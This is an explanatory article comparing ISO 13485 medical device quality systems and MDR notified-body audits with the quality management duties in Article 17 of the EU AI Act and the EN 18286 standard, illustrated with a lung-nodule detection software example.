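# ISO 13485 and the quality system duties of the EU AI Act

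## How device makers' quality systems are built and audited

ISO 13485 is the international standard for medical device makers' quality management systems. A quality management system (QMS) is the set of written policies, procedures and records an organisation uses to control how it designs, makes, checks and follows up its products. The standard covers how the company works, including who approves a design, which tests come before a release and what staff do with a complaint. It doesn't set technical limits for particular products, such as a scanner's maximum error rate or the materials allowed in an implant. EU law requires device makers to run a QMS, and most base theirs on EN ISO 13485, the European edition. Article 17 of the EU's 2024 AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, and many makers of AI-based devices are subject to both laws.

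The device model is much older than the AI Act's. ISO 9001, the quality standard for organisations of any kind, dates from 1987. The first edition of ISO 13485 followed in 1996 and the second in 2003 (Swanson, 2022, *The Differences and Similarities between ISO 9001:2015 and ISO 13485:2016*). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) published the third edition in March 2016 and confirmed it without change in 2025.

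Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on CT scans for a radiologist to check. The European Union's medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), or MDR, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of its Annex VIII, software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is in at least class IIa, and higher where a wrong decision could do serious harm. The maker of a device in class IIa or above cannot vouch for it alone and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices and their makers before the devices are marketed.

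### What ISO 13485 requires

The requirements of ISO 13485 are in clauses 4 to 8. Clause 4 requires the company to write a quality manual (4.2.2), keep a file for each type of device (4.2.3), and control its documents and records (4.2.4 and 4.2.5), so that nobody works from an outdated procedure and an auditor can later reconstruct who decided what. Clause 5 makes top managers responsible for the quality system. They set the quality policy, appoint a representative to look after the system, and review at planned intervals whether it still works and whether new regulations require changes.

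Clause 6 covers resources: competent staff, infrastructure, a suitable work environment and contamination control. The last has little relevance to a software company. The scope clause of the standard itself, ISO's *Medical devices*, allows a company to leave out any requirement of clauses 6, 7 or 8 that does not apply to its activities or its device.

Clause 7, product realisation, covers a device from planning to delivery, including risk management throughout (7.1). Its core is clause 7.3 on design and development, which the industry calls design controls. The makers of the nodule software would first plan the work (7.3.2) and write down the design inputs (7.3.3), such as the smallest nodule the software must find and the scanners it must work with. The outputs (7.3.4) include the finished code and the trained model. After reviews (7.3.5), the makers would compare the outputs with the inputs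 (verification, 7.3.6) and then test whether the device does its job in its intended use (validation, 7.3.7). Software may pass verification by finding every nodule of the specified size, yet fail validation because the specification did not match what radiologists need. Clause 7.3.8 covers the transfer to production and 7.3.9 covers later changes, such as retraining the model on new scans. The company would have to assess the effects of such a change before release.

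Under clause 8, if a hospital reports that the software misses nodules close to the chest wall, the company records the complaint (8.2.2), decides whether it must notify the authorities (8.2.3), looks for the cause, corrects it and checks that the correction worked (8.5.2). The company also takes preventive action (8.5.3), which removes the causes of problems that have not yet occurred.

A reader who knows ISO 9001 will recognise most of this, and Swanson finds no conflicting requirements between the two standards. ISO 9001 aims to satisfy customers, and its 2015 edition leaves a company largely free to decide which documents it needs. ISO 13485 aims to ensure that devices are safe, effective and compliant with regulation, so it requires far more documents, including design records, device files and complaint procedures. The two standards also define risk differently. Swanson warns that ISO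 9001's more general definition, which has no direct link to harm, could lead companies to consider business risks when deciding what level of risk is acceptable. A new edition of ISO 9001 is unlikely to remove these differences. *Revision of ISO 9001* (2025), from the Irish standards body NSAI, gave October 2026 as the expected date, and *ISO 9001:2026*, from its American counterpart ANSI, describes the core principles as intact.

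### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Article 10(9) of the MDR requires manufacturers of all devices except those still under clinical investigation to set up, document, maintain and continually improve a QMS proportionate to the device's risk class and type. It lists thirteen aspects that the QMS must address. It does not mention ISO 13485, and manufacturers may design their QMS without following that standard.

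Under Article 8, anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers, expressly including those for quality management systems. A European standard becomes harmonised once the European Commission has requested it and published its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) lists EN ISO 13485:2016, with its 2018 corrigendum and 2021 amendment, as entry 10. The Commission added the 2021 amendment in a decision of January 2022, and the presumption applies from publication.

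Under Annex IX of the MDR, the notified body must presume that a QMS which satisfies the harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, "unless it duly substantiates not doing so". A maker that designs its own system has to show that it meets each requirement, which is enough reason for most companies to follow the standard.

The scope of the presumption depends on Annex ZA, which the 2021 amendment added to the European edition. In the text that the Slovenian standards body SIST (2021) published, the annex contains an assessment of each requirement in Article 10. The assessments for the thirteen aspects of the QMS are as follows.

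| Coverage by EN ISO 13485 | Aspects in Article 10(9) | What the standard lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Management responsibility (c); resources and suppliers (d); product realisation (g); corrective and preventive action (l); monitoring, data analysis and product improvement (m) | Nothing |
| Partial | Regulatory strategy (a); identifying the applicable safety and performance requirements (b); risk management (e); post-market surveillance (i); communication with authorities and others (j); reporting of serious incidents (k) | The MDR's details, such as an explicit demand for a documented regulatory strategy, or the time limits for reporting incidents |
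| None | Clinical evaluation (f); checks on unique device identifiers (h) | The MDR's specific rules, though the standard has a general requirement on each subject |

The gaps exist because ISO wrote the standard for use all over the world, and where it touches on local law it mostly requires the company to follow "applicable regulatory requirements". *European amendment published for medical devices quality management system standard*, a commentary from BSI, the British standards body, concludes that makers and notified bodies must work the missing European rules into the standard's processes. One easily overlooked gap is that the MDR requires continual improvement of the QMS, whereas EN ISO 13485 explicitly requires only that the system stay effective.

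EN ISO 13485 gives no presumption of conformity for clinical evaluation. This is a large gap for the nodule software, because the clinical evaluation part of its file holds the evidence that the software helps to find cancers.

### The notified body's work, from application to surveillance

Annex IX of the MDR describes the QMS audit and the accompanying checks on device files. The steps here follow the regulation as adopted in 2017, because the European Commission's proposed revision was still pending in December 2026.

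The maker first applies to one notified body (Section 2.1) and declares that it has not applied to another for the same system. It submits the QMS documentation, a draft declaration of conformity, the clinical evaluation plan and its procedures for following up devices on the market.

The audit comes next (Section 2.3). At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing the technology, and the team must visit the maker's premises and, where appropriate, those of its suppliers. For the nodule software, auditors might follow one design change through the records, from the first proposal through the tests to the signed release.

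Alongside the audit, the notified body reads technical documentation, the file of evidence on the device. It assesses the file of every class III device. For class IIa and most of class IIb, it assesses representative samples, taking into account novel technology and earlier results. It will therefore read the file of a company whose only product is the nodule software, but a company with a dozen similar class IIa products may put some of them on the market before the notified body has read their files.

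If the system passes, the notified body issues an EU quality management system certificate. This is separate from an ISO 13485 certificate, which shows only that the system meets the standard. The maker then signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The notified body must approve any substantial changes to the QMS or to the range of devices (Section 2.4).

Surveillance continues while the certificate is valid. The notified body audits the maker at least once every 12 months (Section 3.3) and samples further files. It also makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years to test devices from production, the market or both against the technical documentation (Section 3.4). If a tested sample departs from the documentation, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate (Section 3.7). A lead auditor should generally not serve the same maker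 for more than three years in a row.

The MDR left the pace of assessment to device makers and notified bodies, and the results were very uneven. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) therefore sets maximum times: 30 days from a complete application to a signed contract, 120 days for the QMS audit, 90 days for each product file and 20 days for the certificate. The notified body may stop the clock up to four times during the audit while the maker answers questions, so the audit can take much longer than 120 calendar days. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, according to Eglovitch's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* (2026).

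### The PIP fraud and the limits of auditing

The best-known failure of this model happened under the MDR's predecessor, Directive 93/42. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that the French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, and patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

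One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and sued TÜV Rheinland in the German courts. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that a proper look at PIP's business records, together with unannounced audits and product tests, could have exposed the fraud. A commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, even if PIP had systematically deceived it, but the German courts had so far rejected such claims.

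The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In its judgment of 16 February 2017 (Case C-219/15), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the maker's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that the notified body's role is to protect the end users of devices (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*), but it left to national law whether a patient could claim damages for a breach.

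The PIP case gave weight to an old criticism that a QMS audit examines processes more than products. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes notified bodies under the directive as charged with "the inspection of processes", and this focus was the weakness. An auditor who reads purchasing records learns what the company has written about its silicone. Finding out what is in the implant requires testing the gel or comparing the records with outside evidence. The case shows that an audit that relies on the maker's own records offers little protection against a maker who lies. Because PIP was a fraud, it is poor evidence about honest companies, for which records are a good way to find mistakes.

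The EU adopted the MDR on 5 April 2017, seven weeks after the judgment. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* had reported doubt about whether notified bodies still needed to make unannounced visits. The MDR made these visits compulsory and added the product tests. For class III devices, which include breast implants, surveillance must also cover essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished devices. Such a check could have shown that PIP had too little approved silicone for the implants it sold. Article 10(16) also requires makers to have financial cover for their potential liability. This eases the difficulty of linking pre-market checks to liability for defective products, which van Leeuwen (2017) sees in the PIP cases in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's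 New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*.

The new product tests show less about software. Every copy of the nodule software is the same, so a sample can confirm that hospitals run the version in the file, but not that it performs well on a new hospital's patients. That evidence has to come from the clinical evaluation and follow-up on the market, and the notified body sees it mainly in documents the maker has written.

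### The standard outside Europe

The United States has gone further than the EU and made the standard binding law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporates ISO 13485:2016 into its rules for device makers through the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in effect since 2 February 2026. US law prevails wherever the two conflict. The FDA still carries out its own inspections. It neither requires nor issues ISO 13485 certificates, and holding one does not exempt a company from inspection, according to the agency's questions and answers on the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Its inspectors may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule did not let them see. Because the regulation refers to the 2016 edition, a revised ISO 13485 would bind American makers only after the FDA had amended the regulation.

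The Medical Device Single Audit Program is meant to reduce duplicate audits of the same company by several countries. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the programme, a recognised auditing organisation visits the maker once and checks its QMS against the standard and the rules of up to five markets: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU is only an observer, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*, so a company that also sells in Europe still needs a notified body.

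## How quality system duties entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Article 17 of the AI Act will be familiar to anyone who has run a device maker's quality system, but its wording suggests that the EU only partly modelled it on device quality management. The article repeats phrases from the MDR and takes at least as many from a general EU template for product law. There is little sign that anything in it comes directly from ISO 13485.

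The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of an AI-based device is normally its manufacturer. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal divides high-risk AI systems into two main categories. The first is AI in products that already need an outside assessment before sale, such as the lung nodule software. The second is stand-alone systems that mainly affect fundamental rights, such as software that helps officials examine visa applications. Annex III of the Act lists these stand-alone systems by use.

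### The thirteen points of Article 17(1)

Providers of both kinds of system must have a QMS that ensures compliance with the Act, and must set it out in written policies, procedures and instructions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, which gives the official consolidated text, lists thirteen aspects that the QMS must include.

The maker of the nodule software would begin with a strategy for regulatory compliance (a), which covers the assessment the product needs and how the company handles later modifications. It would describe how it designs the software and verifies the design (b), how it develops the software and controls its quality (c), and which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often (d). It would also name the technical standards it applies (e). If it applies a harmonised standard only in part, or if the standards do not cover every requirement, it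 has to say how else it will comply.

Data management (f) covers every operation on data before the product reaches the market, such as collecting scans, having radiologists label them and filtering out unusable images. Article 9 of the Act prescribes the risk management system (g). Once hospitals are using the software, the company monitors its performance (h) and reports serious incidents (i).

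The last four points concern the organisation. The company needs procedures for communicating with authorities, notified bodies and customers (j) and for keeping records (k). It must manage its resources, including the security of its supplies (l), which for a software company could mean continued access to another firm's pre-trained model. An accountability framework (m) sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff under each of the other points.

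All thirteen points were in the 2021 proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council changed few of them. They added data acquisition to point (f) and extended point (e) to requirements that the harmonised standards do not cover. Point (i) of the proposal required procedures for reporting both serious incidents and malfunctions, but the final text mentions only serious incidents. Under the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to specified harm, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The larger changes were to the paragraphs after the list.

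### Two older texts behind the wording

In 2008 the European Union adopted Decision 768/2008/EC, a template for future product laws. It lists conformity assessment procedures, called modules, and lawmakers choose the ones that suit a product. Under module H, full quality assurance, a manufacturer runs a quality system for design, manufacture and final testing, and a notified body approves and audits that system.

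Article 17 follows module H closely in several places. Both texts require documentation "in a systematic and orderly manner". Module H's requirements cover, in order, the manufacturer's techniques, processes and "systematic actions" for design control and design verification, those for quality control and quality assurance, and the tests "before, during and after manufacture", with their frequency. Points (b), (c) and (d) of Article 17 have the same content in the same order, but refer to development instead of manufacture. Point (e) also closely matches a provision in module H.

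The EU's law on pressure equipment, *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), contains the same phrases, adapted to vessels and their welded joints, so none of this is specific to medical devices.

Device law is the more likely source of points (a), (h) and (j). The list in Article 10(9) of the MDR opens with "a strategy for regulatory compliance, including compliance with conformity assessment procedures", then covers procedures for managing modifications to the devices. Article 17 of the AI Act has the same sentence, but refers to "the high-risk AI system" instead of the devices. BSI's *Have you documented your strategy for regulatory compliance?* describes the strategy as a new requirement for device makers under the MDR and the in vitro diagnostics regulation (IVDR). Both the MDR and Article 17 also require the "setting-up, implementation and maintenance"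 of a system for following products on the market, and their points on communication list nearly the same parties. Both lists have thirteen points, though that may be chance.

| Article 17(1) of the AI Act | MDR Article 10(9) | Module H |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy (a) | Almost identical (a) | No match |
| Design, development and testing (b, c, d) | Same subject, other words (g) | Almost identical |
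| Standards and other specifications (e) | Loose match (b) | Almost identical |
| Data management (f) | No match | No match |
| Risk management (g) | Same subject (e) | No match |
| Monitoring after release (h) | Almost identical (i) | No match |
| Serious incidents (i) | Same subject (k) | No match |
| Communication (j) | Almost identical (j) | No match |
| Record-keeping (k) | No separate point | Same subject |
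| Resources and supply (l) | Same subject (d) | No match |
| Accountability (m) | Management only (c) | Management only |
| No match | Clinical evaluation (f), device identifiers (h), corrective and preventive action (l), monitoring and measurement (m) | Monitoring whether the quality system works |

The proposal documents the influence of general product law, but the influence of device law is an inference from the wording. Recital 52 calls for rules consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system of product law, and cites Decision 768/2008/EC as part of it. Recital 54 says that the provider should establish "a sound quality management system" but does not explain where the list of aspects came from. The memorandum lists medical devices, machinery and toys as examples of products under the framework, but does not mention ISO 13485.

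The inference that Article 17 drew on the MDR is strong, because the sentence on compliance strategy is too long and specific to have arisen twice by accident. The case for ISO 13485 as a source is weak. Annex ZA lists the lack of an explicit requirement for a regulatory strategy among the standard's gaps, so the closest match between Article 17 and device law cannot have come from the standard. ISO 13485 probably had some indirect influence through the MDR, since "resource management", the subject of point (l), is the title of the standard's clause 6 and also appears in the MDR's list. Article 17 is better understood as related to ISO 13485 within EU product regulation than as copied from it.

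### What Article 17 adds and leaves out

Data management is the clearest addition in Article 17. Under ISO 13485, the maker of the nodule software could treat its training scans as part of design and development, but the standard has no clause on how to collect or label them. Article 17 explicitly requires the QMS to cover both. This suits machine learning, where a labelling mistake can do as much damage as a coding mistake and is harder to find.

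The accountability framework in point (m) is a smaller change. The MDR already requires the QMS to address the responsibility of management, and ISO 13485 requires a company to define who is responsible for what. Point (m) extends the duty to other staff and ties it to every item on the list.

Device makers manage the risk of harm to patients and users. Point (g) adds risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, because Article 9 of the AI Act covers them too. Suppose the nodule software finds fewer cancers in women because most of the training scans came from men. A careful device maker would already treat this as a safety problem, but under the AI Act the company's risk procedures must also address it as possible discrimination.

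Article 17 has no counterpart to clinical evaluation, which is one of the largest parts of a device maker's work. This omission matters more for the visa software than for the nodule software, for which the MDR still requires clinical evaluation. The visa software's provider must test and validate the system, but Article 17 does not require a study of whether officials make better decisions with it than without it.

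Corrective action is not on the list, but Article 20 of the Act covers it. The article, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This duty is a response to a particular failure, whereas the MDR requires a standing process for corrective and preventive action. A provider could therefore comply with Article 20 after each fault without ever examining why similar faults kept occurring.

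Article 17 also omits internal audits and the periodic review by top managers that ISO 13485 prescribes. The MDR does not list internal audits either, but device manufacturers normally carry them out because they follow ISO 13485. Article 17 also has no equivalent of the MDR's duty of continual improvement or of module H's requirement to monitor whether the quality system works. Providers with an ISO 13485 system will already carry out internal audits and management reviews. For other providers, much depended on whether EN 18286, the European standard for Article 17, added them.

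### Existing quality systems and smaller firms

During the 2020 consultation on AI rules, several respondents warned the Commission against duplicating existing duties. The proposed Article 17 still made an exception only for banks. Parliament and the Council added what is now Article 17(3), which applies to providers that already have QMS duties under another EU law for their sector. Such a provider "may include" the thirteen aspects in the QMS it has under that law. The maker of the nodule software can therefore keep one quality manual, add procedures for training data, and widen its risk procedures to cover fundamental rights.

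Under Article 17(3), the company does not need a second quality system, but it must still meet all thirteen points. Article 17(4) is more lenient towards financial institutions. If they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial law, the Act treats them as meeting its QMS duties, except those on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. A device maker with a certified QMS gets no similar exemption and has to show that its system covers the AI Act's points.

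In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Recital 18 confirms that providers of AI in regulated products may merge the quality systems. A new Article 2(13), in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows limits on specific duties, including those in Article 17, where product laws such as the MDR already give equal or higher protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

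The burden of Article 17 depends heavily on whether a company already has a QMS. A device maker can extend its existing one, while a start-up that sells visa software has to build one from nothing. Costs were part of the Commission's case for regulating only high-risk systems. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022), an outside study, informed its assessment of the options.

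Article 17(2) adjusts the duty to the size of the provider. The 2024 text added that a provider of any size must still keep the rigour and level of protection needed for its systems to comply. Under the 2026 amendment, the adjustment should particularly benefit small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. The MDR instead scales the QMS to the device, so a five-person company that makes a class III implant needs a more demanding system than a large company that makes bandages.

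In 2024, Article 63 also allowed microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, to comply with certain elements of the QMS in a simplified manner. Since the 2026 amendment, it has covered all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, which excludes many subsidiaries of larger groups. It does not cover small mid-caps. Under the Act, Commission guidelines are to specify which elements a firm may simplify. *Quality management system guideline*, from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, gives practical advice on the individual elements. For a small device maker, Article 63 can lighten only the duties the AI Act adds, because the MDR's own QMS duties are unchanged.

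### Providers that assess themselves

Under module H, as under the MDR, an outside body audits the quality system. The AI Act keeps this audit for products such as the nodule software but drops it for most stand-alone systems. Under the 2021 proposal, providers of stand-alone systems would carry out the conformity assessment themselves, except for remote biometric identification. The 2024 Act kept self-assessment as the rule outside biometrics. The company that sells the visa software must have a QMS, and it checks for itself that the QMS complies with Article 17.

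The European Commission said that certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with AI, and that AI posed a different kind of risk. It therefore proposed to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Of the respondents to the 2020 consultation who gave a view on enforcement, more than half preferred self-assessment before sale combined with official checks afterwards. Support was strongest among business associations.

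The shortage of auditors was a good reason in 2021 not to require QMS audits, but it does not make an unaudited QMS equivalent to an audited one. Under device law, makers of most class I devices also must run a QMS but do not need a notified body to audit it. However, class I is the lowest risk class, for products such as bandages and walking frames, while the AI Act applies the same arrangement to systems it classifies as high-risk.

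Public authorities can still examine the QMS later. Article 18 requires providers to keep its documentation available to these authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. But unlike a device maker's notified body, the authorities do not have to approve the QMS before the first sale, so the visa software could be in use for years before anyone outside the company reads the QMS procedures.

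## From Article 17 to a European standard, 2023 to 2026

Article 17 lists what a quality system must include, but gives auditors few criteria for judging it. It requires "test and validation procedures", for example, without explaining what makes a test plan adequate. In EU product law, harmonised standards supply this detail. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published in the Official Journal.

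The request went to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects covered by the request, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and quality management. JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, took on the work. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft the standards.

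The committee missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI in the Digital Omnibus. For AI in regulated products, such as the nodule software, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

The quality management standard was the first to be ready. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments on a draft, began on 30 October 2025. CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, gave the end of January 2027 as the publication date, but the committees finished earlier. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 at the end of July.

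The Commission checks whether a standard reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, and the citation creates the presumption of conformity. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A week later, European Parliament Research still counted it as the only harmonised standard under the Act.

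The consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Outsiders have found the process harder to follow. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

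### Why the existing standards did not fit

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation governs its AI activities, and the organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives. Even a hospital that buys all its AI from other companies can follow it.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act's quality system. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act's final text.

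Under ISO/IEC 42001, the maker of the nodule software could adopt the objective of halving the time radiologists spend on each scan. It could manage that objective well and still sell software that breaches the AI Act.

JTC 21 nevertheless reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), states in notes that its clauses on top management, quality policy, quality objectives and corrective action are adapted from that standard. According to the notes, the criteria for the policy and objectives now derive from "the regulatory purpose".

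ISO 13485 already has a regulatory purpose, but it covers only medical devices and related services, and it mainly addresses harm to patients and users. A company that provides visa software has no use for requirements on device files or sterile packaging, and the standard does not address discrimination. The Commission's FAQ does not discuss ISO 13485, but the standard's scope is enough to rule it out as a common standard for all providers.

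### What EN 18286 requires

The full title of EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, echoes the subtitle of ISO 13485, "Requirements for regulatory purposes". Both standards are meant to help companies satisfy regulators, but EN 18286 addresses only the EU AI Act, while ISO 13485 is intended for use with regulators anywhere.

According to CEN, the published edition covers providers in any sector and is primarily for those with high-risk systems. The clauses described below come from the October 2025 draft, and their wording or numbers may have changed before publication. The draft's scope covered the "improvement" of a quality system as well as its maintenance, but the published scope does not mention improvement.

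CEN-CENELEC's draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". According to a note, this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, nodule software that radiologists like is still of poor quality if it lacks the logs the Act requires.

Clause 4 requires a compliance strategy, in which the provider chooses how to meet each of the Act's requirements for the product, such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy. It can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solutions. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and show with objective evidence that the product meets the requirement. While EN 18286 remains the only cited standard, providers normally have to do this for most requirements.

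Clauses 5 to 7 cover management responsibility, planning, resources, staff competence and communication. Clause 8, product realisation, has the same title as clause 7 of ISO 13485 and similar contents, but adds a subclause on data management (8.5). Clause 9 covers suppliers, changes, monitoring, serious incidents and faults in the system. Clause 10 covers review and improvement.

The draft fills some of the gaps in Article 17. Providers must review the quality system at planned intervals and whenever a serious incident investigation finds it inadequate. They must look for the causes of each fault and check whether similar faults exist or could occur elsewhere (9.6). The draft defines internal audits and lists their results among the things a review should consider, but no clause requires providers to carry them out. A start-up that follows the draft exactly could therefore have a less thorough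 system than a device maker with ISO 13485.

Annex ZA links the draft's clauses to the Act. According to the annex, the draft covers all thirteen points of Article 17(1), the duty in Article 72 to monitor products after release, and the basic duty in Article 11 to draw up technical documentation. It does not cover Article 17(2), on the size of the provider. Coverage of risk management depends on a system that complies with Article 9, for which JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, prEN 18228.

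Article 40(1) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which are mainly about the product, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The draft is also inconsistent, because it defines essential requirements as those in Section 2 but lists Article 17 among them in Annex ZA. Authorities will probably accept the presumption for Article 17, since the Commission requested a quality management standard and then cited it, although a literal reading of the 2024 text gives the presumption less support.

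Two other annexes match the draft's clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The draft has no such table for ISO 13485, although its introduction uses that standard as its example of an existing system, so device makers have to work out the correspondence themselves. Like Article 17(3), the introduction allows a single quality system, and it recommends that device makers build the new requirements into their existing processes.

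### Extending an ISO 13485 system

Device regulators give the same advice. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities, and the AI Board, its counterpart under the AI Act, published a question-and-answer document, MDCG 2025-6. It confirms that manufacturers may integrate the AI Act's quality system elements into the QMS they already run under the MDR or IVDR.

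The table compares the procedures of a typical ISO 13485 system with CEN-CENELEC's draft.

| Procedure (ISO 13485 clause) | Verdict | What the company does for the AI Act (draft clause) |
|---|---|---|
| Document and record control (4.2.4, 4.2.5) | Stays | Checks retention periods and adds the new records (4.5) |
| Corrective action (8.5.2) | Stays | Applies it to breaches of the AI Act too (9.6) |
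| Internal audit (8.2.4) | Stays | Widens the audit programme to the new procedures |
| Management review (5.6) | Needs an addition | Reviews the system after a serious incident that exposes a weakness in it (10.2) |
| Responsibilities and competence (5.5, 6.2) | Needs an addition | Names who answers for each AI Act duty and finds expertise in fundamental rights (5.3, 7.2) |
| Risk management (7.1) | Needs an addition | Assesses risks to fundamental rights (8.1) |
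| Design and development (7.3) | Needs an addition | Sets requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and record-keeping (8.3, 8.4) |
| Purchasing (7.4) | Needs an addition | Checks suppliers of data, labelling and pre-trained models (9.2) |
| Design changes (7.3.9) | Needs an addition | Decides whether a change is a substantial modification under the Act (9.3) |
| Feedback and monitoring (8.2.1) | Needs an addition | Uses the system's logs and looks for unequal performance between groups (9.4) |
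| Incident reporting (8.2.3) | Needs an addition | Reports breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights (9.5) |
| Data management (no clause) | New | Controls data from acquisition to deletion or archiving (8.5) |

Most of the work consists of adding to existing procedures, such as those for risk management. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The draft's definition is nearly the same but adds interference with fundamental rights, so a company must assess harms that its engineers and doctors may never have studied. The draft recommends, but does not require, consulting affected people, or human rights organisations where that is impossible.

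Incident reporting is simpler for device makers than the draft suggests. Article 73(10) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits their reporting under the Act to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. They still report deaths and injuries under device law. The draft sets time limits of two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths and 15 days for other serious incidents.

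Data management needs its own procedure. The draft lists the data operations from Article 17, from acquisition to retention, and adds processes for data requirements, planning, preparation and decommissioning. A device maker probably does much of this already, but its data scientists may keep the details in notebooks and code comments that auditors have not asked to see.

### One change, step by step

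Suppose the nodule software has been on the market for a year when four new hospitals start using it with a different make of scanner. The software finds 94% of nodules in the original hospitals but only 86% in the new ones, below the company's minimum of 90%. The company notes the shortfall in a monitoring report, opens a corrective action file and decides to retrain the model on scans from the new hospitals.

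The company first writes a change request with an assessment of the change. Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The draft lets providers describe changes in advance, including the data, the test methods, the limits for acceptable results and the combined effect of several changes. If the company described this kind of retraining before the initial conformity assessment, it checks the change against that plan. Otherwise, it must explain in the change assessment whether the new model still complies and whether the modification is substantial.

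The hospitals now become suppliers of data, so the company evaluates them as it would any other supplier and keeps the evaluation and the data agreement. It then creates a dataset record that shows where the scans came from, which ones staff excluded and why, how radiologists labelled the scans, and how the company divided them between training and testing. This is the main record that an ISO 13485 system might lack.

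Next, the company updates its risk management file. One clinical risk is that the model improves on the new scanners and gets worse on the old ones. The company also compares the patients in the old and new data. If the new hospitals treat mostly older men, the retrained model might miss more nodules in women, so the file needs an entry on discrimination too.

The design team adds the new scanners to the design inputs and writes a test plan before training begins. The retrained model must find at least 92% of nodules in the new hospitals, lose no more than one percentage point in the old ones, and perform about equally well for women and men. The draft requires such acceptance limits. Setting them before testing keeps the company from choosing limits that the model has already met.

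The first retrained model finds 93% of nodules in the new hospitals but only 89% in the old ones. It fails, and the verification report records the failure. The team adds more of the original scans to the training data and updates the dataset record. The second model finds 93% in both groups of hospitals, passes the comparison between women and men, and has its own verification report.

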